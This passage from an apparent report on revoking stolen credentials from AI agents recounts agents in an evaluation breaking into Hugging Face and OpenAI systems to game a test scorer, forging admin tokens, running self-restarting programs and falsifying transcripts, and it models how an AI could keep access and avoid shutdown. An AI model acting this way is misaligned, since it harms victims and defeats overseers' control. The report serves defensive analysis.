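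| Rebuilding the machines | Software that the agents had installed | Credentials they had already copied |
| Revoking credentials | Use of the copies from any computer | The flaws, which could expose the replacements |
| Withdrawing a signing key | Tokens that the agents made with it | Other stolen credentials |
| Fixing the flaws | A return by the same route | Access the agents already had |

The timing suggests that the network cut ended the attack. But the attack was already fading, as the number of recorded actions shows:

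| Date | Recorded actions | Average per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 11 July | 7,677 | 320 |
| 12 July | 3,892 | 162 |
| 13 July, until 14:14 UTC | 1,130 | 79 |

The hourly rate had fallen by three-quarters by the end of the record. Wijk and colleagues offer two reasons unrelated to Hugging Face's defences: many of the agents' runs had ended by the morning of 12 July, including those of every central coordinator the investigators identified, and the attack was producing little that helped the agents with their tests.

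The record might also end slightly before the attack did. Hugging Face says in its detailed timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), that it reconstructed the agents' actions from logs on an outside machine they had used as a base (quoted in Schneier, 2026, *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*). It recovered those logs while it was stopping the intrusion, so anything the agents did afterwards would appear only in Hugging Face's own logs.

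The best evidence that rotation worked would be failed attempts to use the old credentials, like those Microsoft saw in 2023, but noze's summary of the timeline mentions none.

Rotation was still necessary. The agents had used a stolen key to connect an outside machine to Hugging Face's private network, and they held credentials for several cloud services. If the key and credentials had stayed valid, an agent could have returned from another computer after Hugging Face rebuilt its machines. A week after the attack, the files in the Organization 1 account still included Hugging Face credentials, and some of the account's files were public. Rotation made at least two of those credentials useless to anyone who found them.

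Most likely, the network cut stopped the agents that were still active, and rotation closed many of the ways back in. But the record would look much the same if the remaining runs had ended on their own.

### How OpenAI found out that its agents were responsible

OpenAI connected its agents to the attack a week after it ended. On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face disclosed the attack, OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether its data had been affected.

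On 19 July, an alert about unusual activity in OpenAI's research systems led its staff to the ExploitGym runs, and from there to the Organization 1 account where agents had been storing files. Some of the files contained Hugging Face credentials. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 20 July so that it could revoke them, and learned that Hugging Face had already rotated two of them in its response to the attack.

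OpenAI and Hugging Face had found the same stolen credentials, so they were probably investigating the same incident. Hugging Face had also found the Organization 1 account and the address of OpenAI's package service. Willison's version suggests Hugging Face had already revoked all the credentials OpenAI found. OpenAI's report mentions only two, and does not give the total or describe what happened to any others.

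Hugging Face contained the attack before anyone knew whose agents were responsible. The credentials it had rotated then helped identify the agents. A revoked credential can still serve as evidence if its owner keeps a record of it.

Once the source was known, OpenAI could also turn the agents off. By 23 July it had shut down all workloads that used the research model's family, except for one little-used version that it found and stopped on 29 July. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the research model itself.

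### Agents used a leftover signing key on 19 July

While some agents were attacking Hugging Face, others were still attacking OpenAI's package service. On 13 July they stole the key the service used to sign administrator tokens, and made a token with it that the service accepted. They left the encrypted key, along with the means to decrypt it and make tokens, in a part of the service that anyone with access to the service could read without logging in.

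On 19 July, agents running a different model in a separate evaluation found this material and used it to make a new administrator token, which the service accepted. They did not need an existing account or any software left running since the first theft. Later that day, agents took control of a wider group of OpenAI's servers and read 956 secrets from the company's central store.

As in the Microsoft case, deleting the agents' accounts and cancelling their tokens would not have kept them out while the service still trusted the key. But OpenAI had not tried this, so the episode isn't an example of a revocation that failed. The company revoked the agents' credentials on 5 July, eight days before they stole this key, and its report records no other revocation before the 19th.

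OpenAI's timeline for the response gives these times:

| Time (UTC) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 July, 12:03 | A monitoring tool raised the alert |
| 19 July, 16:48 | An agent created an administrator account |
| 19 July, 17:37 | Staff began stopping the ExploitGym runs |
| 20 July, 00:55 | Staff deleted the new administrator account |

An agent created the account nearly five hours after the alert. Beginning to shut down the runs before deleting the account made sense, because an agent still running with the signing key could have created another. In the early hours of 20 July, staff removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created, and OpenAI began rebuilding the whole group of servers. OpenAI later removed the package service from that research environment, so a forged token could no longer give access to anything there.

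### What the agents were after

Hugging Face believed that the agents were trying to steal the answers to their tests. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. Many agents had tasks that were probably impossible. OpenAI found that 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and that 93 per cent of the tasks agents discussed on the message board were among those 198.

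According to the passage Schneier quotes, the only customer content the agents reached was five datasets, whose names and files suggested a connection to this test or a related one. Access to Hugging Face was useful to the agents only for getting a better score, and it became less useful as their search turned up little. The agents did protect their access while they were using it. noze describes self-restarting programs on eleven machines. But nothing suggests that staying inside Hugging Face was a goal in itself, so the case is weak evidence about an AI system with that goal.

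### What METR and Redwood could not examine

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and received more than a thousand complete transcripts of agents' work. They took no payment from OpenAI. They focused on 7 to 13 July, the period OpenAI had defined as in scope, according to Greenblatt (2026). That period began just after the revocation on 5 July and ended before agents returned with administrator rights on 19 July.

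OpenAI's own investigation and planned remedies were also out of scope. The researchers did not see OpenAI's report before publication and were not responsible for verifying its contents. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their findings, but they say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where noted. The researchers also found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts they evaluated.

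Most of the evidence about revocation comes from OpenAI and Hugging Face themselves. OpenAI hired the security firm CrowdStrike to validate its key findings, and Hugging Face worked with outside forensic specialists. Soon after Hugging Face published its timeline, noze pointed out that the timeline was the victim's own account and that no independent forensic investigation had confirmed it.

### METR's stolen API key

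METR (2026) disclosed on 31 August that it had itself lost an API key to an outside attacker earlier in the year. In March, a researcher was running AI agents on a cloud machine behind a login page that stopped working without warning, which left the machine open to the internet for several days. The attacker obtained the API key stored there and added their own login key so they could return. Over three weeks, they used about $600,000 in AI model credits, which the models' developer had given METR for free.

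When METR's staff realised that the extra use was not part of an evaluation, they revoked all the researcher's access, stopped the machine and rotated every credential on it. METR and its security consultant found no sign that the attacker got any further, and METR does not name a culprit.

Like Hugging Face, METR took several steps together, but the effect of each step is easier to see in METR's case. The attacker was using the API key to run the models, so cancelling the key was enough to stop that use from any computer. Stopping the machine kept the attacker from logging back in and copying a replacement key.

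The theft went undetected for nearly all of the exposure window. The attacker used about $29,000 of credits a day, but METR regularly ran very large evaluations and was used to strange error messages. The credits were free, so METR had no bill to alert it, and it had no way to set a spending limit on the key. A limit of $5,000 a day would have capped the loss at about $105,000 over the same three weeks, even if nobody had noticed the theft. METR has since added spending alerts to its keys where it can.

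### Other intrusions involving AI agents

In May 2026 METR received a tip that hackers were targeting it. The hackers relied heavily on AI agents to search its public systems for weaknesses. METR turned off nearly all its public services and its staff's access to sensitive data while it investigated. It found no evidence that the hackers had reached private data, so revocation played little part. After a few days METR put one service back online without noticing that it was vulnerable, and learned of the flaw only when an independent researcher reported it.

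The Decoder mentions that METR has documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies, and that Anthropic has reported agents escaping their sandboxes to cheat on tasks. An agent can escape a sandbox without a stolen credential, and then there may be nothing to revoke. It is unclear whether revocation ended any of these incidents.

The Trivy case doesn't settle the question either, because it is unclear whether the autonomous bot in the first attack had any connection to the second.

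## Could revocation cut off an AI system that tries to keep its access?

Revocation could cut off an AI system that depends on stolen access, if issuers cancelled its credentials faster than it found new ones. Revocation alone could not stop a system running on computers that it rents legitimately or that someone willingly provides. In tests, AI models have stolen credentials and copied a model onto undefended machines, but nobody was trying to revoke their access.

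### What the system needs credentials for

An AI system needs computing power and a model to run. It can either use a hosted model, which a company runs on its own servers and customers reach with an API key, or have its own copy of a model's weights, the numbers the model learned in training. It may also need money to rent computers and a way to communicate with people or other copies of itself. If it is attacking or spying on someone, it needs access to their systems too.

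Different organisations may issue the credentials for these needs, and revoking one credential leaves the others working. A system that loses the password to a company's database can no longer read it, but the system keeps running and can look for another way in. If it loses its only source of computing power, it stops running. Defenders therefore gain most by revoking access to computing power or to the model.

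### Four kinds of dependence

| How the system runs | What revocation removes | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| On its developer's servers | Its access to internal tools and outside services | The running program, until the developer stops it |
| By calling a hosted model with a stolen key | The model that makes its decisions | Ordinary programs it has already started, and any other keys |
| From copied weights on a stolen cloud account | Control of the account | Machines already running, until someone stops them, and copies of the weights elsewhere |
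| From copied weights on hardware or accounts obtained without theft | Stolen access to other organisations | The computing power and the model |

A developer can switch off its own servers instead of relying on revocation, but only if it knows the system is running. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined this risk at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and concluded that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR judged that the agents could not have made it highly robust against the companies' security measures, but expected that to change substantially within months. The companies gave METR unusual access, but they could redact non-public information or withdraw before publication.

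A system that calls a hosted model with a stolen key is easier to interrupt from outside. Suppose a program on a rented server relies on the hosted model for every decision. When the model company cancels the key, the program gets error messages instead of instructions. It can try another stolen key, but the company may recognise the pattern of requests and cancel that one too.

The system may have prepared for this by installing its own model. Many models are "open-weight", meaning anyone can download them without a credential. The copy might be less capable than the hosted model, but it would keep working after the company cancelled the key.

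Cancelling the key to a stolen cloud account does not necessarily stop machines that the AI system has already started. AWS's quarantine, for example, leaves existing servers running. The account's owner or the cloud company has to shut them down separately. Neither can invalidate a copy of the system's weights stored elsewhere, because the weights can run on any suitable computer without an issuer's approval.

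A system that pays for its own computers can avoid using stolen credentials. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports that an A100, a chip used to run AI models, rents for $1 to $2 an hour. Renting one all year would cost about $9,000 to $18,000, which a system might earn from freelance programming or receive from a sympathetic person.

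The cloud company could still close the account for breaking its terms without knowing who or what was behind it, but it would have to connect the account to the misuse. It can't make that connection just because the victim has revoked a stolen password. If the system runs on a supporter's own hardware, there may be no account to close, and stopping the system could require a court order or a police search.

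### The race between theft and revocation

Suppose an AI system steals credentials at a steady rate, and each one works for a while before its issuer revokes it. On average, the system then has:

working credentials = rate of acquisition × average lifetime

If an AI system steals 10 credentials an hour and each works for an average of 24 hours, the system has an average of 240 working credentials. Cutting the average lifetime to one hour reduces that number to 10. Faster revocation reduces it further, but the average cannot reach zero while the thefts continue.

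The system may still run out from time to time. If thefts happen independently and at random, the chance that it has no working credential at a given moment is e^(−*N*), where *N* is the average number:

| Average lifetime | Working credentials on average | Chance of having none |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 240 | Practically zero |
| 1 hour | 10 | 0.005% |
| 6 minutes | 1 | 37% |
| 1 minute | 0.17 | 85% |

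In the fastest tests with planted keys, AWS restricted a key in about a minute or less. If every issuer restricted every stolen credential that quickly, the AI system would be without access most of the time.

A few stolen credentials that go unnoticed can matter more than how quickly issuers revoke the rest. Suppose an AI system steals ten credentials an hour, and issuers revoke nine of them after an hour but take 30 days to find the tenth. The average lifetime is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 720 = 72.9 hours, so the system has 729 working credentials at a time. Revoking the nine instantly would reduce this only to 720, while halving the share that takes 30 days to find would reduce it to about 370. A system could exploit this by keeping some credentials in reserve, because unused credentials set off no alarms.

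The formula treats the rate of theft as fixed, but a thief often finds new credentials by using old ones. A stolen token might open a code repository that contains more keys, so faster revocation also reduces theft. If each working credential leads to another every 10 hours on average, it yields 2.4 new ones in a 24-hour life, and the total grows. With a one-hour life, it yields only 0.1, so a system that began with 100 credentials would gain about 11 more before it ran out.

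So revocation alone can remove all of a system's access if the system needs its existing access to find more. If the system can also buy stolen keys or trick people into revealing passwords, defenders have to close those sources too.

### Why revocation might work

Issuers can revoke a credential without knowing who is using it. This matters more when the intruder may be an AI system, because finding out which model is running and who started it could take weeks.

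A few large cloud companies also rent out much of the computing power suitable for AI, and a small number of identity providers handle logins for thousands of organisations. One detection could therefore protect many victims. Okta, for example, sells a feature that lets an administrator end a user's sessions in Okta and in supported applications with one action.

An AI system can also hide on fewer machines than ordinary malware can. The larger model that Air and colleagues copied has about 119 GB of weights and ran on two H100s, which are expensive specialist chips. Models from the most capable companies may need much more. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle to copying in the wild would probably be finding suitable servers that are both reachable and easy to break into.

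Issuers can also act at machine speed by automating their response. Copying a model took 30 to 60 minutes in those tests, much longer than the fastest automatic quarantines of leaked keys took.

Losing all access at once is also worse for an AI system than for a human thief. A person whose stolen credentials all stop working can start again the next day, but an AI system that loses all its computing power has no running copy left to steal new ones. If defenders could stop every running copy and any program set to restart one, even just once, they would not have to keep every credential safe forever.

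### Why it might fail

Air and colleagues point out that nobody can contain a spreading system at a single point, so defenders would have to disable every copy. Stopping them all at once would be difficult for the same reason that large rotations miss credentials. A system might have spare keys from dozens of issuers, each with its own procedures and records.

Automatic revocation is fast only after something has detected the theft, and scanners miss keys that a thief keeps private. Air and colleagues cite a median of 10 days for organisations to detect an intrusion. An AI system that needs an hour to copy itself could make 240 consecutive attempts in those 10 days.

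Owners may then do nothing, as some did even after AWS quarantined their leaked keys. An AI system looking for neglected credentials would not need to act faster than such owners.

Some issuers may not cooperate either. The 24-hour deadline for revoking website certificates does not apply to API keys or cloud accounts. A hosting company that ignores complaints from abroad could leave an AI system running for months, and a business that sells stolen access has no reason to cancel that access.

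An AI system might also use stolen access to set itself up elsewhere. It could use a stolen cloud account for a week to earn money, then rent machines under a false name. Revoking access to the stolen account after that would end the theft but leave the system running on the rented machines.

#### When a revocation does not reach every system

Even a prompt revocation can fail to reach the systems that must enforce it. *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* (Liu, Yu and Zhang, 2026) tested a setup in which eight "gateways" check an AI agent's permission before passing its requests to other software. An identity server sent notice of a revocation to two receivers, each responsible for four gateways. Both confirmed that they had stored the notice, but the researchers blocked one from passing it on.

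That receiver's four gateways then accepted all 112 requests sent to them, out of 225 in total. The result was the same in all 30 rounds and when the researchers repeated the experiment on new machines. The share was about half because the researchers had cut off half the gateways, so it does not indicate how often such failures happen in practice.

The researchers also tested a live agent on ten tasks, twice each. The gateways refused all 31 of the agent's later requests when every gateway enforced the revocation. When the revocation notice did not get through, the gateways allowed 344 requests, 145 of which changed files or databases. The agent used a small older model that was not trying to evade anyone and was only continuing its task. The researchers argue that a revocation is complete only when every gateway has confirmed that it is refusing requests and a separate check shows that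 no forbidden changes occurred.

Work that another system has already accepted can also go ahead after the credential is revoked. An agent might use a token to schedule a payment for Friday, and the token's owner might revoke it on Thursday. If the payment service does not check the token again, the money still leaves on Friday. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) lists queued jobs, reservations and tokens obtained from the original one among the things that can survive revocation.

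The proposed remedy is to withdraw the original authority and make every service that could still act on it refuse new actions. Each service must also account for work it accepted earlier. If a service does not answer, the result counts as unknown rather than successful. The method can give a guarantee only for services registered with it, so it would not cover an account that an agent had opened in secret.

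### How well can AI systems keep their access?

METR uses "rogue replication" to mean an AI system acquiring the resources it needs to operate independently of humans, keeping them and avoiding shutdown. When it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it judged that models developed over the next six months would be very unlikely to be able to do this if progress stayed on trend. It expected the gap between tests and real conditions to be especially large when police or anti-fraud teams were looking for the system. The six-month forecast ended in about April 2026, so it is of little use for judging current models.

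The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests the necessary skills separately with RepliBench, a set of tasks that includes buying computing power from a cloud company and passing the identity checks required for financial services. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time on 11 of the 20 tasks, while two models exceeded 60 per cent by summer 2025.

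The models were better at getting computing power and money than at copying themselves onto machines and keeping access to them. That favours revocation, which targets their weakest skill. But it also suggests that systems may learn to pay for computers before they learn to keep access to stolen ones, and revoking stolen credentials does little to stop a system that pays. AISI considered success in real conditions unlikely, because its tasks are simplified and a real system would have to complete several steps in a row unnoticed.

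Air and colleagues, at Palisade Research, tested the steps together. They told each agent to break into a deliberately vulnerable server, find a login there, install a copy of a model and start it. Some of the results were:

| Model | Runs | Refused | Working copies | Success when it did not refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 36 | 0 | 2 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 43 | 6 | 6 | 16% |
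| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 40 | 4 | 29 | 81% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 82 | 46 | 12 | 33% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model | 59 | 11 | 16 | 33% |

Qwen copied its own weights, while the Claude and GPT models, which cannot access theirs, installed a different Qwen model. An agent running on a hosted model could therefore leave behind a working open-weight system before anyone revoked its key.

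In another test, Qwen3.6-27B copied itself from one machine to the next across Canada, the US, Finland and India. The researchers gave it one instruction at the start, and it made three copies in 2 hours and 41 minutes before they ended the experiment.

The experiment fully demonstrated breaking in and copying, but it did not show that an agent could survive defenders' response. Each server had one easily exploited flaw, no security software and a login stored where the agent could find it. The researchers also gave the agent the server's address and made sure the server had suitable chips. The agents were following instructions, so the results do not show that a model would try this on its own.

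The results do suggest how quickly defenders might have to disable copies. If each attempt took an hour, a third of attempts succeeded and vulnerable servers never ran out, each copy would produce another about every three hours. The number of copies would fall only if defenders disabled them in less than three hours on average. The larger Qwen model succeeded in only 6 to 9 per cent of later rounds, which would give defenders 11 to 17 hours. Real servers are better defended and suitable ones are scarce, so defenders would probably have longer, but more capable models have come out since these tests.

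A fuller test would include defenders who notice the intrusion and revoke access. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) comes closer with a scenario in which an automated process repeatedly scales down an agent's services. But the process does this to free up computing resources and does not check for stolen credentials.

### The market for stolen model access

An AI system would not have to steal model keys itself, because criminals already sell them. *Inside the underground market for AI access* (Kirk, 2026) reports discounts of 70 to 90 per cent on normal subscription prices. One victim received a bill for $25,000, and another organisation was charged nearly $1 million before it stopped the fraud. Hackread's *Operation Bizarre Bazaar* describes a single site that offered access to more than 30 AI providers at 40 to 60 per cent off and accepted cryptocurrency.

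Stolen credentials seem plentiful. Kirk, who works for Okta, examined a collection of stolen data released on Telegram in August 2026. The data came from 5,871 infected machines in 162 countries and included thousands of unexpired session tokens for technology and AI companies, along with dozens of working API keys. Sellers also offered software that checks whether a stolen token still works, so buyers can quickly discard revoked ones.

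Some sellers don't need stolen credentials. Kirk describes a service called Poison Claude that sold cheap access to Anthropic's models by collecting the $100 credits that AWS offers new accounts. It had nearly 900 active users. At an AI video company that offered free trials, Okta recorded more than 105,000 sign-up attempts in a month from 251 network addresses. No owner will report these accounts as stolen, so the company that issued them has to recognise the fraud itself.

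Resale also makes each revocation less effective. The reseller gives the buyer a key and passes the buyer's requests through accounts that the buyer never sees. If the model company cancels one of those accounts, the reseller can switch to another, and the buyer's key keeps working. To cut off all the buyers, the model company would have to find all of the reseller's accounts.

The market shows that revocation has not made stolen access scarce, but it is not evidence that AI systems are using that access. The customers Kirk describes appear to be people who want cheaper models or live where the companies do not offer them. Kirk recommends spending limits and restrictions on network addresses, along with some products that Okta sells.

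### Identity and revocation for AI agents

Several proposals from 2026 would make it easier for an organisation to revoke its own agents' access. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends a register that records each agent's owner, which tools it may use and whether it may create other agents. Each registered agent would then receive short-lived credentials with narrow permissions. An administrator could suspend an agent without deleting its record, which would preserve the evidence and make a mistaken suspension easy to reverse.

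*Agent Authenticator* (2026) describes keys bound to an agent's hardware, so a copy of the agent on another machine should be unable to use the original's credentials. The agent must repeatedly prove that it is running in an approved state, and it loses its credential if a check fails. When the organisation's identity provider revokes a session, the system also destroys the matching keys.

Agents can also pass some of their authority to other agents, which complicates revocation. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a contractual "kill switch" that cancels an agent's authority and every credential derived from it, including those of agents it has delegated work to. This does not depend wholly on the agent's cooperation, because services refuse the cancelled credentials.

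These measures work on credentials the organisation gave the agent. The kill switch would not cancel a password the agent stole from another company, because that password does not derive from the agent's original authority.

Standards for agents are at an early stage. In February 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked for advice on a possible project to apply existing identity standards to AI agents. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) includes issuing and revoking agents' keys among its open questions. NIST received more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026).

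The NIST project would begin with agents that organisations run themselves and leave out external agents from untrusted sources. That is a sensible place to start, since an organisation can control its own agents, but a system trying to keep stolen access would usually be external to its victims. The standards could still help indirectly, because an organisation that knows which agents it has authorised can more easily spot an unauthorised one.

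### Would revocation disable the defenders too?

Revocation could also cut off defenders who depend on the same credentials. Booth and colleagues list security among the likely uses of AI agents, including agents that take action themselves. Suppose a hospital has a security agent that reads logs and blocks suspicious accounts, and it runs on a hosted model reached through the hospital's only API key. If an intruder steals that key, revoking it cuts off both the intruder and the agent. Resetting every login session would also lock out the staff investigating the attack until they could log in again.

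An intruder that had copied the security agent's key could deliberately get the key revoked by publishing it where an automatic scanner would find it. The issuer would be right to cancel the key, but the hospital would lose its defender while it was under attack.

Giving every agent its own key avoids much of the problem, because the hospital can then revoke one key without affecting the other agents. Revoking shared authority needs more care. *VERA* (2026) proposes revoking a single link in a chain of delegation, so that an agent with another valid authorisation stays active. Zhu and Wang add a safeguard that lets the agent continue only after its work has been explicitly moved to the remaining valid authorisation. Otherwise, the agent might keep using authority that the owner meant to withdraw.

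Separate credentials are not enough if they all depend on one identity provider and the hospital has to shut it off. Emergency access would let a few trusted people, and perhaps an AI security agent, keep working. The hospital would set it up in advance through a different login system with its own signing key, and keep the credentials offline. These credentials should let the holder read logs, stop machines and revoke or replace other credentials, but not open patients' records. The agent would also need a model that does not depend on the revoked account. The hospital could get one from a second company or, as Hugging Face did in July 2026, run one on its own servers.

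Emergency access would keep a broad revocation from locking out the defenders, which would make it easier to decide to revoke. It would not help them find the stolen credentials or stop a system that has its own computers. It would also give an intruder something valuable to steal. The hospital should therefore require a physical security key for this access, send an alert whenever anyone uses it, and practise using it while the normal login system is switched off.
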